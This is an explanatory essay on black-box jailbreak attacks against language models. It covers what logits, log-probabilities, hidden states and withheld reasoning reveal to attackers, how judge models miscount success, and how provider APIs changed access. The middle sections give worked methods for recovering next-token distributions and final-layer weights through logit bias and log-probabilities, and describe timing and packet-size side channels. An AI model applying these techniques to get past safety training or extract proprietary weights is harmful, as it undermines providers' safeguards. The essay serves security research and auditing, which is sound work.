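# Black-box attacks on language models: what input and output text reveal about a model's internal state

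## What a language model computes and what an attacker can see

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. People who attack a commercial chatbot this way usually see only the text they send and the text they get back, because the model runs on the provider's computers. Security researchers call this a black-box attack. The numbers that would best guide a search for a working prompt, such as numbers showing how close the model came to complying or which rewording brought it closer, exist only inside the model. Much of the research on black-box attacks therefore concerns how much of that internal state an attacker can infer from prompts and replies, and how much less effective the attack is where the inference fails.

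### One step of generation

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in the model then transforms the vectors in turn, using weights, which are numbers fixed during training. The vectors that a layer outputs are called hidden states, and they depend on the text the model is processing.

After the last layer there is one hidden state for each token of the input, but the model uses only the final one to predict what comes next, as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains. It multiplies this vector by a matrix that has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of logits, one raw score per token. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

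pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the text so far is "The dog chased the" and the vocabulary holds three tokens, "cat", "ball" and "car", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. This example adapts one in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then draws one token at random with those probabilities. The user sees "cat" about two times in three, but can't tell from that word that "ball" had almost a one-in-four chance.

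The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop as left-to-right generation. A 300-token reply takes 300 rounds, and in each round the model computes new logits and one token is drawn.

The temperature is a setting that divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits in the example become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "cat" rises to 0.87. At a temperature of 2, it falls to 0.51. A user who gets the same reply ten times in a row but doesn't know the temperature cannot tell whether the model gives that reply a much higher probability than the alternatives or a low temperature has widened a small gap.

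### Three levels of access

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three kinds of attacker by what the target gives away. With white-box access the attacker knows the architecture and the weights, can observe internal states and can compute gradients. With score access the attacker sends inputs and receives output scores for the possible tokens. With text-only access the attacker receives the generated text and no numbers at all. Applied to the step above, the levels look like this:

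| Access | What the attacker learns from one step |
|---|---|
| White-box | The weights, the hidden states at every layer, the logits 2, 1 and 0, and the gradients |
| Score | The word "cat", with log-probabilities of −0.41 for "cat", −1.41 for "ball" and −2.41 for "car" |
| Text-only | The word "cat" |

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, and some providers return a few of them with the text. A full set of log-probabilities contains almost all the information in the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax output, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, but the log-probabilities preserve the differences between logits exactly. Much more information is lost when a single token is sampled from the distribution.

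### What an attacker does with each object

Weights matter mainly because they give gradients. An attacker who has the weights can pick a target quantity, such as the probability that the reply opens with agreement, and find in a single calculation how a small change to each number in the input vectors would raise or lower it. This made attacks on image classifiers efficient. Prompts are harder to attack because they consist of discrete tokens, so the attacker must turn a direction in vector space into a change of word and then check that the change still helps. According to Nasr and colleagues, the best-known gradient attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce a 20-token suffix. They consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and recommend searching in text directly. Against one defence that optimises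 a protective prompt, their gradient attack succeeded on 96% of requests and their reinforcement-learning attack, which proposes prompts in text, succeeded on 98%. Losing the gradient seems to hinder an attacker less here than the record with image classifiers would suggest.

Logits and log-probabilities are continuous, so an attacker who can read them can detect small progress. If a rewording raises the logit of "ball" from 1 to 1.2, its probability rises from 0.24 to 0.28, and an attacker with score access sees the change after one query. An attacker with text alone will most likely read "cat" both times. Similarly, twenty rewordings can each bring a model closer to answering while every visible reply remains a refusal. AutoDAN, an attack that evolves a population of prompts over many generations, depends on the continuous signal. It ranks candidate prompts by the log-probability of a compliant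 opening, according to *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026).

An attacker cannot recover such a score by asking the model to state it, at least in the obvious way. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, tried this on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open image-and-text model whose true logits they could read. As an attack gradually changed a picture, they asked the model to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was about what the picture showed. Nearly all the ratings were 0, 5 or 95, too coarse to show whether one small change had helped.

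Hidden states can indicate whether a model is heading for a refusal before it has produced a word. Collu and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input, on about 10,000 prompts, half of which called for refusal. In each of three open models, the best probe from the first half of the layers sorted unseen prompts with 99% accuracy. But the labels recorded the kind of prompt, not whether the model refused it, so a probe could score well by recognising a harmful topic. *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (2026) checks what the models actually replied. It reports almost perfect separation, from the tenth layer of LLaMA2-7B onwards, between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered. This comparison leaves out the harmful prompts that the model answered, which are the ones an attacker cares about,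 so it still can't separate the effect of topic from that of refusal.

Intervening on the hidden states gives better evidence. Researchers take the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts, and call it a refusal direction. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts that Arditi and colleagues found one such direction governing refusal in 13 open chat models, and that adversarial suffixes succeed by suppressing it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction is too simple an explanation. On either account, hidden states contain information about refusal that the text of a refusal does not convey.

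It is less clear how much an attack gains from reading the model's internal state. Collu and colleagues replaced AutoDAN's usual score with the output of a probe. On the largest model they tested, Qwen-3.6-27B, a probe at layer 10 of 64 made each round of search 60 to 72% faster, but the success rate fell from 89% to about 80%. On the two smaller models, they also reversed the search to favour prompts that the probe scored as likely to be refused, and the success rate hardly changed. Random word substitution accounted for most of the success on those models, so the probe's signal added little even though it was easy to read.

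### The text-only threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do, what the attacker lacks and what counts as success. With text-only access, the attacker has a harmful request g and a budget of B queries, where a query is one prompt sent to the target and the reply to it. The attacker sends a prompt p₁, receives a reply r₁, then sends p₂, and so on. Each prompt may depend on all earlier prompts and replies. The attack succeeds if some reply complies with g within B queries.

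*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) describes this attacker in almost the same words. The attacker writes arbitrary prompts, observes outputs and iterates, without access to weights, gradients, internal representations, training data or the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues also withhold logits and log-probabilities. Other papers allow the attacker much less. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry consortium, the attacker sends a single prompt and cannot adapt. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) also limits the attacker to one submission per constructed prompt, but lets other models help write it.

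All of these papers use the term "black-box", but they disagree about what access it covers, including whether it covers log-probabilities. Nasr and colleagues count an attacker who receives logits as black-box, whereas *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls an attacker with log-probabilities gray-box. They also classify AutoDAN differently from one another: Collu and colleagues describe it as a black-box method, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* describes it as a white-box one. AutoDAN needs the probability of a reply that the attacker has chosen in advance, but its search doesn't need gradients, so it belongs with score access.

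Papers also differ on whether a black-box attacker may use a surrogate, an open model that the attacker can inspect and uses as a substitute for the closed target. Zhang and colleagues rule out all auxiliary models in their own method. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, permits surrogates but forbids pre-filling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) describes its setting as strictly black-box, but its attacker analyses the internal representations of a separate open model and applies the findings to the target. That is consistent if "black-box" describes only what the target returns, but a successful attack with this label may still depend heavily on another model's hidden states.

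These differences make any count of studies by access level imprecise. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) counts 36 black-box, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box studies among 65. Readers would need each study's threat model to tell how many of the 36 worked from text alone.

An attacker can get a logit or a hidden state if the provider returns it or if the attacker can compute it from the model's weights. With an open model, the attacker can compute both even if the provider returns only text. The seven models that Niloy and Rahaman attacked all have public weights and ran on a local server, so the text-only limit was a rule of the experiment, and anyone could have rerun the prompts and read every logit. With a closed model, the attacker has only what the provider returns. If the provider starts returning log-probabilities, the attacker can use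 those but still can't get the hidden states, because computing them requires the weights.

### How researchers count success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a reply judged compliant. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* writes it as

ASR = (1/|D|) Σ 1[C(LLM(x)) = 1]

where D is the set of requests, x runs over the prompts built from them, and C is a judge that returns 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one. Reading thousands of replies by hand is expensive, so C is normally another language model, the judge model. Many attack programs also consult a judge while they run, to decide which prompt to develop next. Its errors then steer the attack as well as the score.

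Researchers have no common definition of compliance. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates. They found that some studies count any reply without an explicit refusal as a success, some require a real attempt at an answer, and others require the reply to fulfil the harmful purpose. The choice can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. Niloy and Rahaman traced part of a discrepancy of this kind between two judges to punctuation. Their rule-based judge looked for stock refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, but Llama-3.1-8B often wrote curly ones, so the judge counted those refusals as successes. The success rate on that model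 was 40.8% under the rule-based judge and 18.4% under a judge that assessed content.

Judge models make subtler mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several of them with 6,642 human labels on replies to attacks and found them only slightly better than chance. The sample included only replies that one automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so the result applies to doubtful cases and not to the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Attacks that generate thousands of attempts and stop at the first positive verdict collect those doubtful cases. In one comparison, the attack that ranked strongest by the judge's count ranked weakest after correction for false positives. However, when Collu and colleagues had a person blindly check 100 of their judge's verdicts, the person and the judge agreed on 98.

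An evaluator's published error rates do not always carry over to new replies. Measured against human labels, Maple and colleagues' evaluator missed 16.4% of violating replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any collection of replies as unsafe, but it flagged 11.08% of the benchmark's replies without attacks and 18.65% with them. Its error rate on the benchmark must have been quite different, so the true rate of harm is uncertain.

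### The rest of the deployed system

The provider of a commercial chatbot places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's text. The model processes both together, so the system prompt affects the hidden states that the user's words produce. An attacker who has downloaded the same open model but does not know the system prompt will compute different hidden states from those in the deployed product.

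Providers also add filters. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes guards that stand before the model and check prompts, and guards that stand after it and check replies. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, set out a system in which the model and the filter work on a prompt at the same time. The system holds back the model's reply until the filter has decided, then releases it or substitutes a refusal. The attacker's aim becomes to find a prompt Q that maximises

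Pr[DEF(Q) = Pass and JUDGE(R) = True]

where DEF is the filter's decision and R the model's reply. The attacker observes only the combined outcome. A refusal on the screen may mean that the model declined, or that the model complied and the filter discarded the answer, and those two cases call for opposite conclusions about the model's internal state.

Reasoning that the user does not see adds a further layer. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, using the same token-by-token loop, and a provider can withhold that part. The probability of a visible word then becomes an average over all the reasoning z that might have come first:

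P(word | prompt) = Σ_z P(z | prompt) × P(word | prompt, z)

The same prompt can produce different answers because the model sampled different reasoning each time, even if each answer was nearly certain given the reasoning before it. This also affects attackers with score access, because the log-probability of the first visible word is conditional on the reasoning sampled in that run, which the attacker does not know.

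## What model providers return and what they withhold

Developers send prompts to a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), and the provider decides which numbers to return with the text. In 2023, users of some OpenAI models could read the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step and raise or lower any token's logit. Outsiders combined the two features to reconstruct full next-token distributions, and from those they recovered part of a production model's weights. OpenAI's strongest models of late 2026 return no log-probabilities, as far as its documentation shows.

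### Scores and sampling controls in late 2026

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its text interfaces, a developer can request log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position and set a temperature between 0 and 2. The developer can also set a logit bias, which the system adds to a token's logit before sampling and which ranges from −100 (banning the token) to 100 (forcing it). OpenAI warns on the same page that support for these options varies by model, particularly among the newer reasoning models.

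OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature and log-probability options from a request unless the "reasoning effort" is set to "none". This setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and several models don't offer "none".

| Model | Can a developer turn reasoning off? | Log-probabilities and temperature control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
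| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | No, if the GPT-6 rule still applies |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

OpenAI stated the restriction on GPT-6 Astra explicitly in its *Changelog* (2026) on 3 September. The row for the GPT-6.2 models is an inference from OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, which states that both reject the "none" setting. The last row is also partly an inference, because OpenAI tells developers when to remove the options but doesn't state that they work otherwise. An attacker who uses these options gets scores from a model answering without its usual reasoning, so a prompt tuned on those scores may not work once reasoning is back on.

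Developers encountered the same rule in the previous generation of models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one participant tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and got the sampled token's log-probability from all of them. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives per position, but requests for two or more from the other three models produced server errors. Another participant later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. The errors look like faults rather than policy, because OpenAI normally answers a forbidden request with a message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities.

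Support for logit bias is less clear. OpenAI does not include it among the options that GPT-6 users must remove. But Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, listed it in mid-2025 as unsupported on reasoning models, along with temperature and log-probabilities.

Anthropic offers fewer numbers. The reference for its Ruby library, a package for calling Claude from Ruby programs, lists neither log-probabilities nor logit bias among the options for a request. Models released after Claude Opus 4.6 also reject custom values for top-p and top-k, two settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts both, as well as a custom temperature. Anthropic warns in its *Release notes* (2026) that text from that model may lack a watermark if the developer has changed any of these three settings.

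The evidence for Google is older and does not show what Gemini 4 returns. In 2025, the Gemini API had an option to return log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens per step, but only some models supported it. A developer who tried the option on Gemini 2.0 Flash got an error because the model did not support it, and posted the message in *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's forum.

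### Hidden reasoning

Providers also withhold text. OpenAI does not return a model's raw reasoning, though a developer can opt in to a summary. Anthropic returns at most a summary, and on some models omits it by default. Both companies can give the developer an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer can't read but can send back with the next message so that the model can continue from it.

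A reasoning summary is weak evidence about the target model because another model may have written it. When Anthropic introduced summaries, it explained that a different model writes them and that the reasoning model never sees them. Anthropic's earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning.

Hidden reasoning also complicates attacks that last several turns. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reuse reasoning from earlier turns when they compute a new reply, so the reply depends on text that the attacker has never read. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI discards stored reasoning if someone edits an earlier part of the conversation. If an attacker goes back three turns, changes one message and replays the rest, the new reply may differ because of the change or because OpenAI discarded the stored reasoning, and the attacker can't tell which from the visible transcript.

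OpenAI describes these removals as a safeguard against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by the developer Simon Willison, reports that "competitive advantage" was also one of the company's stated reasons when it first hid a model's reasoning, with o1 in 2024. OpenAI does expose raw reasoning in its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* presents this reasoning as a resource for analysis and safety research, but advises developers not to show it to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal confidential instructions.

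### Recovering a distribution with logit bias

The older interfaces let attackers learn far more than the few log-probabilities they returned. Suppose an attacker sees only the chosen token, but can add a bias to one token and set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the token with the highest logit. In the example of "The dog chased the", the logits of "cat", "ball" and "car" are 2, 1 and 0. The attacker sees "cat" and wants to know how much lower the logit of "ball" is.

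Suppose the logits are 2 for "cat" and 1 for "ball". If the attacker adds a bias of b to "ball", the model outputs "ball" when 1 + b is greater than 2, that is, when b is greater than the gap between the two logits. The attacker therefore learns from each query whether the gap is smaller than b. The attacker tries 50 and sees "ball", so the gap is below 50. The attacker then tries 25, 12.5, 6.25, 3.13 and 1.56 and sees "ball" each time. At 0.78 the model outputs "cat", so the gap is between 0.78 and 1.56. By repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range, the attacker gets closer to the true value of 1.

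This is bisection. Each query halves the range, so a starting range of 100 narrows to 100/2ᵏ after k queries. A precision of 0.01 requires 2ᵏ to be at least 10,000, which takes 14 queries, since 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384.

Once the attacker has the gap for every token, applying softmax to the negatives of the gaps (here 0, −1 and −2) gives the model's probabilities, even though the attacker has seen only the chosen words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 1.4 million queries for a single step of generation.

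Log-probabilities make the procedure much cheaper. Adding a bias of b to a token multiplies its odds by eᵇ:

p′ / (1 − p′) = eᵇ × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the token's original probability and p′ is its probability with the bias. Suppose the interface returns only the most likely token's log-probability, and "car" is not normally that token. A bias of 3 makes "car" the most likely token, with a log-probability of −0.41, or a probability of 0.67. Its odds are then about 2 to 1. Dividing by e³, about 20, gives odds of 0.1 and an original probability of 0.09. This takes one query instead of fourteen. If the interface returns five log-probabilities, the attacker can bias five tokens together and cover 100,000 tokens in 20,000 queries.

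*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes how to recover next-token distributions through such interfaces and shows that they can reveal the prompt. A next-token distribution depends on the whole preceding text, including any system prompt the user can't see, and can contain far more information about that text than a single sampled token can. The researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the distribution alone. On Llama-2 7B, it recovered 27% of prompts word for word.

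### From distributions to the final layer

Full distributions also leak information about the weights, because the model computes every logit from the same final hidden state:

zᵢ = wᵢ · h

where h is that hidden state, with d numbers, and wᵢ is token i's column in the last weight matrix, W. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but d is usually a few thousand. All 100,000 logits therefore depend on those few thousand numbers, and most conceivable lists of logits are ones the model can never produce.

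For example, if the model's hidden dimension d is 2 and the vocabulary has three tokens, every list of three logits is a point on the same plane in three-dimensional space. The logits for two unrelated prompts are enough to fix that plane, and the logits for any third prompt are a weighted sum of the first two. If d is 4,096, at most 4,096 prompts can each add a new direction.

An attacker can measure a model's hidden dimension, d, by collecting full logits for more prompts than d could plausibly be. The attacker puts the logits in a matrix Z with one row per prompt and computes its singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. The singular values fall sharply after the d-th, and those that follow are small but not zero because the API rounds its output. Log-probabilities work as well as logits because the two differ only by a constant for each prompt,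 which the attacker can remove by subtracting one token's value from all the others.

The same matrix reveals the final layer, with one ambiguity. If H contains the hidden states for all the prompts, then Z = HW. But for any invertible d × d matrix G,

HW = (HG⁻¹)(GW)

so every choice of G fits the observations equally well. The attacker obtains GW for some unknown G, which is what researchers mean by recovering the layer up to a linear transformation.

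In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the whole final matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20 and found hidden dimensions (d) of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension, but did not publish it, and estimated that extracting the model's full matrix would cost under $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension at about 4,096, at a cost of under $1,000. They also found that once an outsider knows which lists of logits are possible, later queries need to recover only about d logits, which determine all the rest.

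These attacks show that score access can reveal one hidden state. An attacker who has GW and the full logits for a new prompt can solve for the final hidden state, in coordinates that depend on the unknown matrix G. A linear probe trained in those coordinates would work just as well, because training compensates for G. The attacker still can't get hidden states from earlier layers, including the ones Collu and colleagues probed. The final matrix alone also doesn't provide gradients with respect to the prompt, because those have to pass through every layer.

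### How providers closed the gap

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from influencing the log-probabilities it returned. This blocked the one-query method but not bisection, which needs only the chosen token. In the 100,000-token example, bisection takes 1.4 million queries, compared with 20,000 for the one-query method. Carlini and colleagues also devised versions of the attack that work without log-probabilities and need fewer queries than plain bisection.

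Current reasoning models make this harder. When the attacker can't set the temperature, the model chooses tokens partly at random, so one query no longer shows whether a bias exceeds the gap. The attacker has to repeat the query to see how often the model chooses each token. The model may also reason differently each time, which changes the gap. If reasoning models still reject logit bias, as Microsoft documented in 2025, the attacker can't use bisection at all.

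The evidence links only one of these restrictions, the change to logit bias, to the 2024 attacks. OpenAI gives no reason in its GPT-6 guide for withholding log-probabilities. Protection against distillation could explain it as well as the attacks do, since a competitor's model learns more from the probabilities of many tokens than from the one token that was drawn. Log-probabilities may also have become less useful to offer because hidden reasoning makes them harder to interpret for the visible words.

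### What withholding costs

Developers used log-probabilities for ordinary purposes, such as estimating confidence in a model's answers. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described doing this in a system that answered questions from retrieved documents. Such a system can send doubtful answers to a person for checking. After moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, the developer had to remove the feature and asked whether anyone had a replacement. Zhang and colleagues found that models' ratings of their own confidence, the obvious replacement, were very coarse.

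Losing log-probabilities matters, but it is easy to overstate how much. A log-probability measures how likely a particular wording is, not whether the answer is correct. A correct answer may score low because the model could phrase it in several ways, and a common misconception may score high. The developer's post is also only one example of someone relying on the signal, so it doesn't establish how common this was.

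Withheld reasoning drew sharper complaints. Willison called OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning "a big step backwards" because developers could no longer see how the model had handled a complex prompt. VentureBeat reported similar objections from Google's customers in 2025, when the company replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries. Anthropic allowed for exceptions, inviting customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact its sales team.

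Withholding model internals may be a more serious problem for outside auditors. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send prompts and read replies learns only about the inputs they try. An auditor with the weights can run stronger attacks, examine internal representations and fine-tune the model to see which abilities its safety training hides. They also argue that auditors should have documents about training and deployment, which no API returns.

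Evidence from attacks partly supports their argument. Nasr and colleagues found that searching in text worked about as well as using gradients against one defence, so an auditor looking for jailbreaks may lose less without gradients than the argument suggests. But replies alone are poor evidence of why a model refuses, or of whether it has an ability that no prompt has yet brought out.

One objection to wider access is that it would make theft easier, and the extraction of ada and babbage shows that even scores can reveal weights. Casper and colleagues answer that a provider can give auditors more access than it gives the public. Auditors could work in a secure facility, or run white-box methods through an interface that never releases the weights. I think this answers the concern about theft, but the provider still chooses who gets access, and ordinary customers still can't check what they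 are buying.

Customers have reason to check which model they are getting, because a company that resells a model can substitute a cheaper one without telling them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to detect this. Tests that used only the text of replies were poor at detecting subtle substitutions, such as a compressed version of the same model. Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence, but APIs often did not return them. Finlayson and colleagues had defended their own attack on related grounds, arguing that the set of logits a model can produce works as a signature that outsiders could use to detect an unannounced update.

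### Metadata, timing and packet sizes

An API reply contains some information besides generated text and logits. OpenAI reports exactly how many hidden reasoning tokens a reply used. It also marks replies that a content filter interrupted, which makes it easier to tell whether the model or a filter stopped an answer. Since June 2026, OpenAI has offered moderation scores for the prompt and the reply. A separate model produces these scores, so they rate the text but don't show how close the target model came to writing something else.

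Response times also reveal details of the system. Providers save work by caching. They store the computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way, so the second reply begins sooner. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared response times statistically and found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between users. One customer could therefore, in principle, learn that another had recently sent a particular prompt. The timings also indicated that an OpenAI embedding model processed text strictly from left to right, an architectural detail that the company had not published.

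Speculative decoding creates a timing signal more closely connected to token probabilities. A small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Several tokens arrive at once when the models agree, and the output slows down when they disagree, so the timing roughly indicates how predictable each passage was. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2025), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used these patterns to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. At a low temperature, they were right more than 75% of the time with each of four versions of the technique. But picking a prompt from a known list is much easier than measuring a logit, and their result doesn't show that logits can be measured this way.

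Someone who intercepts a user's encrypted traffic can still learn about a conversation from packet sizes. Chatbots usually send a reply piece by piece as the model generates it, and encryption hides the content of each piece but not its approximate length. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used packet sizes and timings from 28 models to train classifiers to distinguish conversations about money laundering from unrelated ones. For many of the models, the classifiers could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm, even in a simulation with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target. OpenAI now adds random characters to streamed replies by default to even out the packet sizes, although developers can turn this off to save bandwidth.

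A successful eavesdropper learns the topic of someone else's conversation, but a person attacking a model through their own account already knows the topic. Timing and token counts, however, reflect how the system produced the reply, and any account holder can record them. They still fall outside text-only access, which is limited to what a printed transcript would show, the words of the prompts and replies.

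## Whether the text determines the internal state

A language model's weights and the tokens it has read determine its hidden states, so anyone who has both can recompute those states. In 2025, researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, different texts almost never produce the same hidden state. An attacker with text-only access can't use either fact directly, because they lack the weights and usually can't see all the tokens. Working backwards from a reply is even harder, since very different internal states can produce the same refusal.

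### Computing hidden states from tokens

The hidden state at a given layer, after the model has read t tokens, is

h = F(x₁, …, xₜ; θ)

where x₁ to xₜ are the tokens, θ stands for the weights and F is the model's arithmetic. F involves no random choices, so the same transcript always gives the same hidden states.

The text can determine the internal state even when the model samples its output at random. After "The dog chased the", the model may draw "cat" by chance, but "cat" then becomes part of the text. The next hidden state depends on "The dog chased the cat", not on how likely "cat" was. As long as every token is visible, the transcript contains the result of every draw.

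In practice, the arithmetic can vary slightly between runs because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests through four open models, five times each, at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the top token. Depending on the model, 5 to 12% of the requests received different verdicts across the five runs, though some of those changes came from the judge model that assigned the verdicts. Rounding differences make recomputed states a little inexact, but if they change a word, the new word appears in the transcript.

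### Different prompts produce different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that a language model almost surely gives every prompt its own final hidden state. This means the function from prompts to final hidden states is injective, or one-to-one. If it mapped many prompts to one state, the state would contain less information than the text. The result holds even though parts of the model discard information. Normalisation, for example, rescales vectors, so vectors of different lengths can come out the same.

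The proof treats the distance between two different prompts' final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different final hidden states. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume. A step of gradient descent, the usual training method, can't map a region that has volume into such a set, so training doesn't make the two hidden states identical either. Since the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, the result covers all pairs of prompts at once.

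The theorem assumes real-analytic activation functions, starting weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) notes that the guarantee does not cover common practices such as clipping gradients or training in low precision. A developer could create a collision on purpose by giving two tokens the same vector.

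On a real computer, the theorem can't hold for every long prompt. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the possible prompts outnumber these values once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens, so some prompts must share a state.

Such collisions appear to be extremely rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model or layer. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model without finding a collision. Von Strauss also found none in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with the internal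 values rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number when the values were rounded to 4 bits.

Injectivity lets someone who has the hidden states recover the text. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm reconstructs a prompt from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed hidden state. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that "invertible", the word used in the title of Nikolaou and colleagues' paper, applies to language models only if the inputs are restricted to real tokens, because arbitrary input vectors can produce the same output.

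Recovering a prompt is useful to an eavesdropper, but an attacker already knows the prompt and wants to know the state, which the prompt determines as long as F is a fixed function. Injectivity adds that the text and the hidden state contain the same information, so a program could in principle use the full text instead of the hidden state without losing any. Injectivity doesn't show how easily a program could extract that information. Two rewordings of a request always produce different states, but the theorem doesn't establish which of them is closer to compliance.

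### What an outsider is missing

For a deployed chatbot, the formula needs more inputs:

h = F(s, x, z; θ)

Here s is the system prompt, x is the visible conversation, z is any hidden reasoning and θ is the weights of whichever model version is answering. An attacker with text-only access knows only x. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that last several turns, assumes that the attacker can't see the provider's safety classifiers either. These classifiers don't affect the internal state h, but they can replace the reply that the attacker would have used to learn about h.

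Without the weights θ, the attacker doesn't know the function that maps text to hidden states. They could run the same text through an open model, but different weights give different hidden states, and it would take experiments to find out whether those are similar enough to be useful. Hidden reasoning also weakens the point about sampling, because the transcript leaves out the tokens sampled during that reasoning.

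In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) proved that the visible tokens determine a model's internal state if nothing is hidden, then tested the effect of a hidden system prompt. They gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B 100 different system prompts, each a single token long, and had the models always choose the most likely next token. The internal states differed, but up to 35% of the system prompts on GPT-2 and 20% on LLaMA-2-7B led to exactly the same output, even over 100 tokens. A single token is a much weaker instruction than a real system prompt, so these percentages are weak evidence about commercial chatbots. However, a real system prompt can be any of an enormous number of texts, and many of them would presumably be just as hard to tell apart from one reply.

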